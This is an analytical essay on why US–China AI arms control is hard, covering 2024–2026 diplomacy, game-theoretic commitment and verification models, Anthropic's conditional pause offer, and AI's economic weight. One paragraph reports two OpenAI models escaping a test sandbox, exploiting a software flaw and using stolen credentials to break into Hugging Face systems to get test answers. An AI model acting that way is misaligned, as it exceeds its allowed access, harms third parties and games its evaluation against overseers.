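# Credible commitment and dual-use economics as obstacles to AI arms control

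## What an AI arms-control agreement would limit, and where talks stand

An arms-control agreement commits rival states to limit, declare or give up some military or militarily useful capability. The best-known examples concern nuclear weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Since about 2023, researchers, company executives and some officials have asked whether the United States and China, home to most developers of the most capable AI systems, could reach a similar agreement on AI. The two governments have talked about the risks of AI since 2024 and have announced a few shared commitments, none of which restricts what either side may build.

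US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent negotiated with Chinese officials about AI in September 2026. He has said that later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Both governments also worry about armed forces letting software make decisions about the use of force.

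### How a frontier model is made

Most proposals target frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, or the things a developer needs to produce them. Developers start by buying chips specialised for the enormous volume of simple arithmetic that AI requires. They install these chips, often by the tens of thousands or more, in data centres with their own large supplies of electricity and cooling. In the field, "compute" means both the chips and the operations they perform.

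A model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. In a training run, which can last for months, the chips process a vast stock of text, computer code and images. At each step the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction a little less wrong. The resulting model can continue a piece of writing but is awkward to use. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. This further training can make an existing model much more capable, so a rule that covered only the first run would miss part of what makes a model powerful.

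A trained AI model is a file. Its developer can run many copies at once and sell access over the internet, or publish the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run the model independently.

Training gives a model general skills, and none of these steps determines whether customers use them for civilian or military purposes. A model that can search a large body of code for mistakes will help a software company repair its product or an intelligence service break into somebody else's. A laboratory can use a model to digest a thousand research papers, and an analyst can use the same model on a thousand intercepted messages. Specialists call technology with both civilian and military uses "dual-use".

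OpenAI disclosed an accident in the summer of 2026 in which two of its models escaped from an isolated test environment, found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the open internet, and used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of the two was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released as a product.

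### Kinds of limit, from weakest to strongest

Under the mildest proposal, each government would tell the other about a serious AI accident or attack, so that neither mistakes an accident for a hostile act. The proposal is usually compared to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Diplomats call such a step a confidence-building measure. It reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side can build.

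A declaration rule would go further by requiring a state to report every training run on its territory above a compute threshold, a set quantity of computation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created a similar domestic rule, under which American developers had to report training runs that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A declaration rule would not prevent any training run, but it would give the other side a list of claims to check.

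An agreement could also ban particular military uses of AI, such as letting an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon or letting a weapon select human targets on its own. Such a ban restricts only conduct, so an army would keep its models, chips and engineers, and could in many cases return to the forbidden use by changing software.

A slowdown would restrict AI capability itself. Governments might cap the compute in a single training run, require a delay between one generation of models and the next, or restrict the use of AI systems to design their successors. A halt would forbid training beyond some level. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter in March 2023 that asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In October 2025 it organised a second statement, calling for a ban on superintelligence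 (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and until the public supports building it.

The more restrictive an agreement is, the more it would depend on verification, which means gathering evidence about whether a party is complying and judging whether that evidence is good enough. If a rival fails to send a warning through a hotline, a government loses some information, but if the government stops training AI models while the rival secretly continues, it may fall behind.

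### The diplomatic record, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their own accounts of the meeting. The statement covered only that decision, which neither government had shown any wish to give to a machine, and neither side offered the other a way to verify compliance.

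On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 of them had signed by the following day. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their main worry was AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked Washington to back work with other countries on the technical means and institutions needed to control how fast such automated development advances. They wanted to be able to slow down later if necessary, and by their own account the means to do so did not yet exist. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

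Two months later the governments made more formal arrangements. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi was then in Washington on a state visit, and at its end each government announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two announcements, which appear together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use almost the same wording, and both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". However, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) used "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, while China's State Council used "AI". The Americans also promised the next exchange "by" November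 and the Chinese "in" November, the month that Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also gave.

Neither text goes much beyond this. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. An accident like the one at Hugging Face might or might not qualify, and a government that wanted to keep it quiet could say that it did not.

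The two sides also disagreed publicly, within days, about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a post quoted by Stan that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks an important pathway and, according to The Express Tribune, advocated a central role for the United Nations in governing AI at the same briefing. A month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should discuss rules and standards for the whole world, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

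On 10 November Bessent said Washington expected the dialogue to include exchanges of good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same report, Trump said when he agreed to the alert system in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

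Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first wording would cover even a single drone's choice of target, while the second might cover little more than the order to begin an operation.

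The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, with no reference to military use. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It is safer to treat the understanding as an American description of a conversation than as a joint statement.

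It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen summit would advance it, but the promised exchange may have consisted only of the leaders' own conversation. The Chinese account of the summit contains no separate session, result or date for another round, and Bessent reported none of these in his interview. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

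| Measure | Date | Does it limit capability? | Does it provide for verification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | No; it concerns one use of AI | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | July 2026 | No; company staff asked a government for tools | No, though the tools could serve that purpose |
| US–China dialogue on AI | September 2026 | No | No |
| US–China incident channel | September 2026 | No | No |
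| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI | November 2026 | No; it concerns military decisions | Neither side has described any |

The two governments have agreed to notification, the least demanding of the proposed measures, and have made loose promises about military use. They have not agreed to declare training runs and are not close to agreeing to a slowdown. Bessent's explanation of the November understanding suggests why they could reach it. He told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A promise to keep a human in the chain of command does not set either country back in the race to build better systems.

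Washington moved the other way on issues that affected the AI race. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained open when the leaders parted. The United States was thus limiting Chinese compute unilaterally, without accepting any limit on itself.

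The leaders' reluctance to accept limits seems to explain only part of why the United States and China, which both acknowledge the risk, have not agreed to binding ones. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. His administration speaks of risk mostly as something to manage while staying ahead. But Xi, Wang and Guo all called for human control or common rules, and none of them named a limit that China would accept on its own models. Even the American laboratory staff who wanted the option of slowing down did not propose that their companies go first. Experts told Nolan that a company slowing down alone would risk falling behind less cautious rivals, and that the laboratories wanted a government-backed arrangement that could confirm everyone was slowing at once. Companies in one country can look to their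 government for that, but the United States and China have no authority above them to provide it.

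## Why a promise to hold back is hard to believe

No authority above governments can enforce their deals, so each government has to judge whether the other will still want to keep its word later. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. A commitment problem arises when two sides never make a deal that would benefit both because at least one would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even between governments that understand each other perfectly and would both rather hold back together than race.

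### Two states and a pause

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to pause work on frontier models or race ahead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) gives each country a score for each outcome, which combines the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, the country's share of control over what comes afterwards, and the costs of development. Gan chose the numbers for illustration, and the basic argument depends only on how they rank the outcomes.

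| Score for the state choosing the row | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Race | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If both governments pause, each scores 2.5, compared with 1.0 if both race. But a government that races while its rival pauses scores 3.2, and one that pauses while its rival races scores only 0.6. Each government scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1.0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promising to pause doesn't remove it because the scores stay the same.

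Governments deal with each other for decades, though, and one that cheats this year may lose by it later. Suppose the same choice came round every year, and each government paused until it caught the other racing, then raced for good. A government that cheated would gain an extra 0.7 in the first year. If its rival found out, it would lose 1.5 in every later year, the difference between pausing together and both racing. How much those losses matter depends on the government's patience, which theorists express as a discount factor, δ (delta). A government with a δ of 0.95 values a gain due next year at 95% of the same gain today. For that government the later losses add up to 28.5, so even a 2.5% chance of discovery would deter it. With a δ of 0.5, the chance would have to be about 47%.

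The folk theorem in game theory generalises this result. As *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarises it, repeated dealings can sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough and detect and punish cheating well enough. The punishment must also be credible, because a threat will not deter anyone if carrying it out would hurt the punisher more than doing nothing. It is credible in Gan's game, where a government that discovers its rival racing scores 1.0 by restarting its own programme and 0.6 by continuing to wait.

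The threat of retaliation can support a promise only if the victim of cheating survives to carry it out. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Repeated meetings do not help, because whoever keeps the truce may be killed before he can retaliate.

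Some researchers deny that AI is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence could bring war, a loss of control over the AI, or the end of democracy in the winning country, so a government that understood this would not want to race alone. In the paper's example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Each state therefore does best by doing whatever its rival does. Theorists call this a trust dilemma, in which a state has reason to race only if it doubts that its rival will hold back.

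Which game the two governments are playing depends on what they believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and varies how bad the catastrophe would be, how much the winner would gain and how far apart the rivals are. When the catastrophe is bad enough, each state pauses out of self-interest, whatever the other does. When it is less bad and the two are nearly level, both race. The cases in between are the trust dilemma and a lopsided one in which the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to win.

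Fearon doubted that two states would have much trouble with a pure trust dilemma, since they could talk to each other. Yet talks between the United States and China have produced no limit on either side's models. This is weak evidence that at least one of them still sees something to gain by racing alone, or does not think the danger outweighs that gain.

### When the balance of power is about to change

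The prisoner's dilemma treats every year as the same, but AI may make some years very different from earlier ones. Fearon's main argument is about what happens to bargains when power shifts.

Fighting is costly and risky, so, as Fearon showed, there is almost always some settlement that both sides would prefer to war. They may miss it because each has secrets about its strength and an incentive to bluff, or because they cannot commit themselves to keeping a deal. Suppose one state is rising and will be much more likely to win a war next year than it is now. It can offer its rival generous terms today, but nothing will stop it from demanding better ones next year. The declining state can foresee this. If the coming shift is large compared with the cost of fighting, it does better to attack now, even if both sides know each other's strength and aims. Fearon stresses that the declining state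 fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders watched Russian military power grow and feared the consequences for their Austrian ally. Russia might have wished to promise not to press its advantage in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, because greater strength would have drawn Russia into a more aggressive policy whatever its leaders intended.

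Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of failed bargain. A deal breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides together save by not fighting. In his version of Fearon's model, if the states are patient, the declining state fights when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, where *d* is the share of the prize that war would destroy and Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough, because a chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 points.

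A war between the United States and China could easily belong to the second case, which is somewhat reassuring. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt that either would attack to stop the other's AI programme. Policymakers may dismiss a decisive AI advantage as science fiction, cyberattacks might not work, and bombing data centres would mean striking a nuclear power. But it also notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

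In arms control, however, the usual alternative to a deal is a race, which harms both sides much less than a war would. They therefore gain less by avoiding it, and by Powell's logic a smaller expected shift in power is enough to make them prefer racing. Only leaders who believe the race could end in catastrophe would see a benefit from a deal as large as the one that keeps nuclear powers from fighting.

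Powell also covers bargains over sources of power, such as a mountain pass. Giving one up strengthens the other side, which can then demand more. If only one country pauses AI development, it makes this kind of concession.

### How much cheating a state must be able to detect

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turned these ideas into a condition that an arms-control agreement has to meet. In their model one state may secretly arm, and another can reward it for refraining or respond to arming with weapons of its own, sanctions or war. The question is whether a deal can work without inspectors, so that the watching state must rely on its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages. It can if

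δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ (delta) | Value of the next round relative to this one | 0.95 |
| λ (lambda) | Chance that one round of cheating succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ (tau) | Chance that the other side detects a round of cheating that fails | to be found |
| S | Surplus that the deal creates for the two states together | 5 |
| k | Cost of arming for one round | 0.2 |
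| G | What the cheater gets from success, minus what it gets under punishment | 12 |

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A round of cheating costs k and has probability λ of bringing G, which is discounted slightly because it arrives a round later. The left-hand side is what the cheater puts at risk. The watching state can offer at most the whole surplus, S, as a reward for compliance, and it can withdraw the reward in two situations. Either the cheating succeeds, in which case everybody learns of it at once and the deal ends, or it fails but leaves traces that the watching state detects, which happens with probability τ(1 − λ).

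With the example values, the temptation is 0.95 × 0.1 × 12 − 0.2, or 0.94, and the value at risk is 0.475 + 4.275τ. The deal therefore holds only if τ is at least about 0.11. This threshold applies in every round, so a state that kept cheating under that level of surveillance would have roughly even odds of succeeding before its rival caught it. Deterrence does not require near-certain detection, because a state may prefer to keep a valuable deal if it expects cheating to end the deal about half the time.

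These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured their equivalents for AI, but varying them shows what the answer depends on. Raising G from 12 to 16 increases the required τ from 0.11 to about 0.20. If G falls to 7, the deal holds without surveillance, because the loss of the surplus after a successful breach is enough of a deterrent. With G back at 12, doubling λ to 0.2 raises the required τ to about 0.30.

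Coe and Vaynman give nuclear examples of both effects. A country with skilled nuclear engineers needs closer watching than one without them, because a secret programme there would succeed sooner. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less watching than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter much less when a state already has a hundred. Civilian profits from AI change both k and S, as the next section explains.

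The model allows for missed violations but not for false alarms, so a state that has kept its promise never looks guilty. In practice, a busy data centre might be serving customers or training a forbidden AI model, and a government that punished every suspicious sign would soon wreck an agreement that both sides were honouring. The model also assumes that success becomes public immediately. Other states can detect a nuclear test because it shakes the ground, but a developer can finish a powerful AI model and keep it for internal use. The cheater might then enjoy its gain while still benefiting from the agreement, and the true requirement would be stricter than the formula suggests. The assumption that only one state can arm matters less, because Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results hold when both can.

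If a state's own intelligence gathering falls short of the required τ, its rival could make up the difference by admitting inspectors, but inspections create their own security problems.

### Would a lead in AI last?

Much of the disagreement about AI agreements is about G, the gain from breaking one. A state that broke a pause and got six months ahead might gain very little, or it might gain the ability to dictate terms to everyone else, in which case no one could punish it.

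In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the extreme case of what they call a decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability to get one's way by every means of power and to stay in that position indefinitely. They give two reasons why a country heading for such an advantage would struggle to reassure others. First, its good behaviour while rivals can still hurt it is weak evidence of how it would behave when they cannot, and a penalty that looks large now might look trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. Second, its leaders or their intentions may change before the power arrives. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts the chance that a country which alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage at more than 50%, though this is a personal judgement not based on a model or data.

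The usual argument for a lasting lead is that AI will speed up AI research, so whoever is ahead will pull further ahead. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published internal evidence of such a speed-up in *When AI builds itself*. According to the paper, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems in May, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. On a standard exercise in making a small model train faster, Claude's average improvement rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

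Anthropic cautioned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain and that the staff estimates were probably somewhat high. In one experiment, AI agents given an open problem in safety research closed 97% of a performance gap, against 23% for two human researchers, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Claude was also weaker at choosing what to do next. Its suggestion beat the researchers' 64% of the time when they had taken a wrong turn, but only about 20% of the time when they had already chosen well. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark nevertheless put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

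These figures are good evidence that AI was accelerating research at one leading company. They do not show that acceleration makes a lead last, because rivals can also use AI in their research, and ideas spread. Katzke and Futerman argue that gradual gains would spread across borders before anyone could turn them into dominance, and that rivals would see the danger in time to interfere. They argue that a decisive advantage requires a very sudden leap, large enough to defeat an opponent's nuclear deterrent. Patell and Guest also stress that a country would have to meet many demanding technical conditions before it could ignore nuclear retaliation. They add that if rivals expect to catch up eventually, a promise of restraint has to hold only until the rivals catch up.

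The sudden leap makes G large, which is bad for an agreement. But Katzke and Futerman argue that it also makes loss of control more likely, in which case the cheater may gain nothing. A government's view of G therefore depends on whether it expects to control what it builds, and the more confident it is, the more tempted it will be to cheat.

A lead can ruin an agreement if it lasts longer than the other side takes to respond, and Gan tried to estimate how long that would be. In his scenario, the follower starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original gap because 81% of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. To deter a secret advance, the leader needs about a 32% chance of discovering it within those twelve months.

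A promise to hold back becomes harder to believe as the pause goes on, because both countries keep installing chips and a programme that restarts in secret moves faster the later it begins. After a year of compliance, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. Surveillance therefore has to detect violations sooner, which makes it more expensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than either side gains from the deal. If surveillance cost half as much, that point would come after almost 32 months. These dates are not forecasts, because they depend on assumed payoffs and on a follower modelled on another group's scenario. The mechanism is more robust than the dates because it requires only that compute keeps growing while frontier AI stays frozen.

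Gan's scenario also gives a follower some reason to keep its promise. If it cheated from the first day while the leader waited out a full three-year pause, it would overtake the leader's frozen model. But the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. In this scenario, cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a cyberattack or a crisis.

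Short-lived leads should therefore make restraint easier. Roussel and colleagues also find that the less the winner gains, the less both sides need to fear a catastrophe for a mutual pause to hold. But close competition makes restraint harder. In their model, racing is most likely when the competitors are nearly equal, and in Gan's, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of twelve. The two countries could find that neither can stay ahead for long or has much time to react.

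### Anthropic's offer to slow down

In the same publication, Anthropic made a conditional offer, much like a strategy in a repeated game. It wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It expected to slow or pause its own development if other developers at or near the frontier did so and if systems existed to verify that they had. It did not offer to stop first, arguing that a pause by one laboratory would change who was in front but achieve little else.

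Anthropic acknowledged that the conditions for a pause were far from being met. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, with agreement on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. The company considered training runs far easier to hide than missile silos and called the incentive to cheat enormous, "because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it was describing a low τ and a high G.

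In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy of never training a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The change was consistent with the prisoner's dilemma, but it also gave outsiders a reason to wonder how long a new promise would last.

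Many critics doubted Anthropic's offer from the start. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days earlier, shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion, and a warning that its product might soon build its own successor could also serve as advertising. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic of using safety to win rules that would hold back its competitors, which it denies. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). He put the chance of a slowdown at zero, citing first Elon Musk and then China.

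Five researchers in Shanghai set out a Chinese view in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They noted the timing of the listing and described the company's willingness to pause as vague. Anthropic released two new models five days after making the offer. They also pointed to its work for American national security agencies, citing a press report that it had sent engineers to help the National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. They thought this work made its call for a global pause on safety grounds less persuasive. They also doubted that anyone could verify a pause, since companies could claim to have slowed down while continuing in private.

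Some of this criticism is unfair because Anthropic's offer was conditional. Releasing a model did not break the company's word, since nobody else had paused. But the condition is also why the offer revealed so little about the company. A promise is informative about whoever makes it only if an insincere promiser would have to give up too much to make it, which is what Patell and Guest mean by a costly signal. Anthropic's offer would take effect only when rivals in several countries stopped, under a verification system that does not exist, so making it required no sacrifice. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have made the same offer as one that wanted a pause.

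Anthropic had sent a more expensive signal earlier in the year. It refused to let the Pentagon remove its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by telling federal agencies to stop using its technology. The company said this could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. Researchers at Fudan University acknowledged the dispute but noted that the two bans mainly protect people in the United States. The refusal therefore gave readers in China little evidence that Anthropic would keep a promise to hold back.

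Other American developers moved closer to Anthropic's position over the summer. In early June OpenAI had argued that elected governments, rather than any one company, should set the pace of AI. By late July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped word the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If American companies agreed to slow down, they would have fewer rivals to worry about, but Beijing still would not know what Washington intended. The Trump administration had not endorsed Anthropic's proposal, and even if Chinese officials had believed the company's promise, Anthropic could not bind its own government to it.

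## What states would give up by limiting AI

A country that limits AI could lose income as well as military strength, whereas one that gives up nuclear weapons can keep its nuclear power stations. A government will want to know the size of that loss before it restricts its own AI companies. Estimates of the income measure three things: what companies spend on building AI, what customers pay to use it, and how much more people produce with its help. Spending is the easiest to see, and most claims about AI's importance to the economy refer to it.

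### What the construction boom adds to growth

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026. AI investment contributed about 0.73 of a percentage point, roughly a third of that growth, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*. The estimate comes from three Federal Reserve economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They had to infer it from broader categories because the national accounts don't report AI investment separately.

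The calculation adds up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers. A category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. If computers made up 1% of GDP and real investment in them rose by 10% in a quarter, they would add 0.1% to GDP that quarter, or about 0.4 percentage points to the annualised growth rate.

When an American company buys a server assembled in Taiwan, statisticians count the purchase as investment and subtract the same amount as an import, because the server was made abroad. Soto and colleagues therefore subtracted net imports of computers and parts from their estimate. They first scaled these imports down, because some imported computers go to households and don't count as investment. The correction lowered AI spending's contribution from about 1.18 points to about 0.73 in the first quarter, and from 0.75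 to 0.14 in the last quarter of 2025.

US growth reached 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). But in the data the government revised in November, AI-related imports subtracted about as much from growth as computer and software investment added (Econbrowser, 2026, *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*). That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, so AI's full contribution to growth was probably somewhat above zero.

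Estimates of AI's share of growth depend as much on which spending categories are counted as on which quarter is measured. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, Knightley (2026) attributed 50% of growth in the year to mid-2026 to technology investment on the broadest definition, 44% on a narrower one and 36% after subtracting net imports. He settled on about a third. To isolate AI, the research group Epoch AI instead projects the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and counts only spending above it. Soto and colleagues warn that such projections become less reliable as other trends interfere.

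Company accounts can mislead about the scale of AI investment. Amazon is consistently the largest spender among the big technology companies, but servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025, with much of the rest in warehouses and logistics. The big companies also increasingly lease data centres, so their reported capital spending leaves out part of what they have committed to pay for. Knightley's trade figures, which give some idea of the scale, show that American imports of computers, chips and related goods tripled in two years to $60 billion a month.

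The lasting loss of output from building less for AI would be smaller than the growth accounts imply, because some of the builders, electricity and capital would go elsewhere. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, points out that investment in other buildings has fallen since the start of 2025 and that businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, adds that data centres have squeezed out home building, though high mortgage rates have hurt it too. A sudden stop could cause a larger loss while the economy adjusted.

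### Revenue, productivity and the forecasts

Revenue from AI services is harder to measure, because the largest companies rarely report it separately. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga estimated it from the rental price of AI chips and how heavily data centres use them. They calculated that services from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as investment had so far. More of this income stays in the United States. Asian factories make most of the chips, but American companies own the largest cloud services and rent out computing power at home and abroad.

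Households buy little AI directly. Knightley cites data from two American banks suggesting that only 2–3% of households pay for AI tools, typically $20–30 a month. When a business buys AI services, statisticians count them as an input to whatever it sells, so the benefit may appear in the output of a law firm or an insurer.

Productivity gains are potentially the largest benefit and so far the least visible. Experiments consistently find that people do particular tasks faster with AI, but Soto and colleagues found no clear gain for the economy as a whole by mid-2026. Industries more exposed to AI did have faster productivity growth, but this had been largely true for years. A programmer who writes code faster may still wait for somebody to review it. Surveys also suggest that many businesses that report using AI use it lightly. With earlier technologies of this kind, measured gains arrived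 years after the investment.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects vary enormously. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, published in 2025, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over in that time, about 5%, by the typical cost saving. In 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over a decade, assuming that it was widely adopted and that AI could automate about a quarter of work. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed arguments about explosive growth the same year and found growth of 30% a year plausible if AI could do nearly everything people do, including research and building more AI. They did not think anyone should be confident that such growth would happen.

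These forecasts differ mainly over how much work AI will do. On Acemoglu's assumptions, a pause of a few years would cost little. On Erdil and Besiroglu's, each year of delay would cost more than most countries have ever gained in a year. But AI that can replace every worker is also the most likely to frighten governments into a deal, so the leaders who expect to give up the most may have the most reason to agree.

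### China's plans

China has written its economic hopes for AI into policy. Its latest five-year plan makes AI central to an effort to take "the commanding heights" of science and technology, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

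Chinese officials also worry about the risks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thinks powerful American cyber models have given Beijing a real incentive to discuss misuse and crisis communication. But she says Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so she expects it to write new rules while speeding up deployment. Lonergan quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins".

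### Who would bear the loss

Investors would probably lose first. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and mid-2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose by 130%, and American households' financial assets grew from $109 trillion to $142 trillion. Knightley assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, which comes to about $144 billion a year in extra spending, or 0.44% of GDP. This is a high estimate of AI's effect, because it attributes the whole increase in wealth to AI. Even so, the economy now depends on high share prices. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) calculated that GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth merely stopped growing in 2026, which would happen if shares fell 7% in the second half of the year.

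Share prices reflect profits that investors expect from models nobody has built yet, so they could fall on the day two governments announced a limit, long before any data centre lost a customer.

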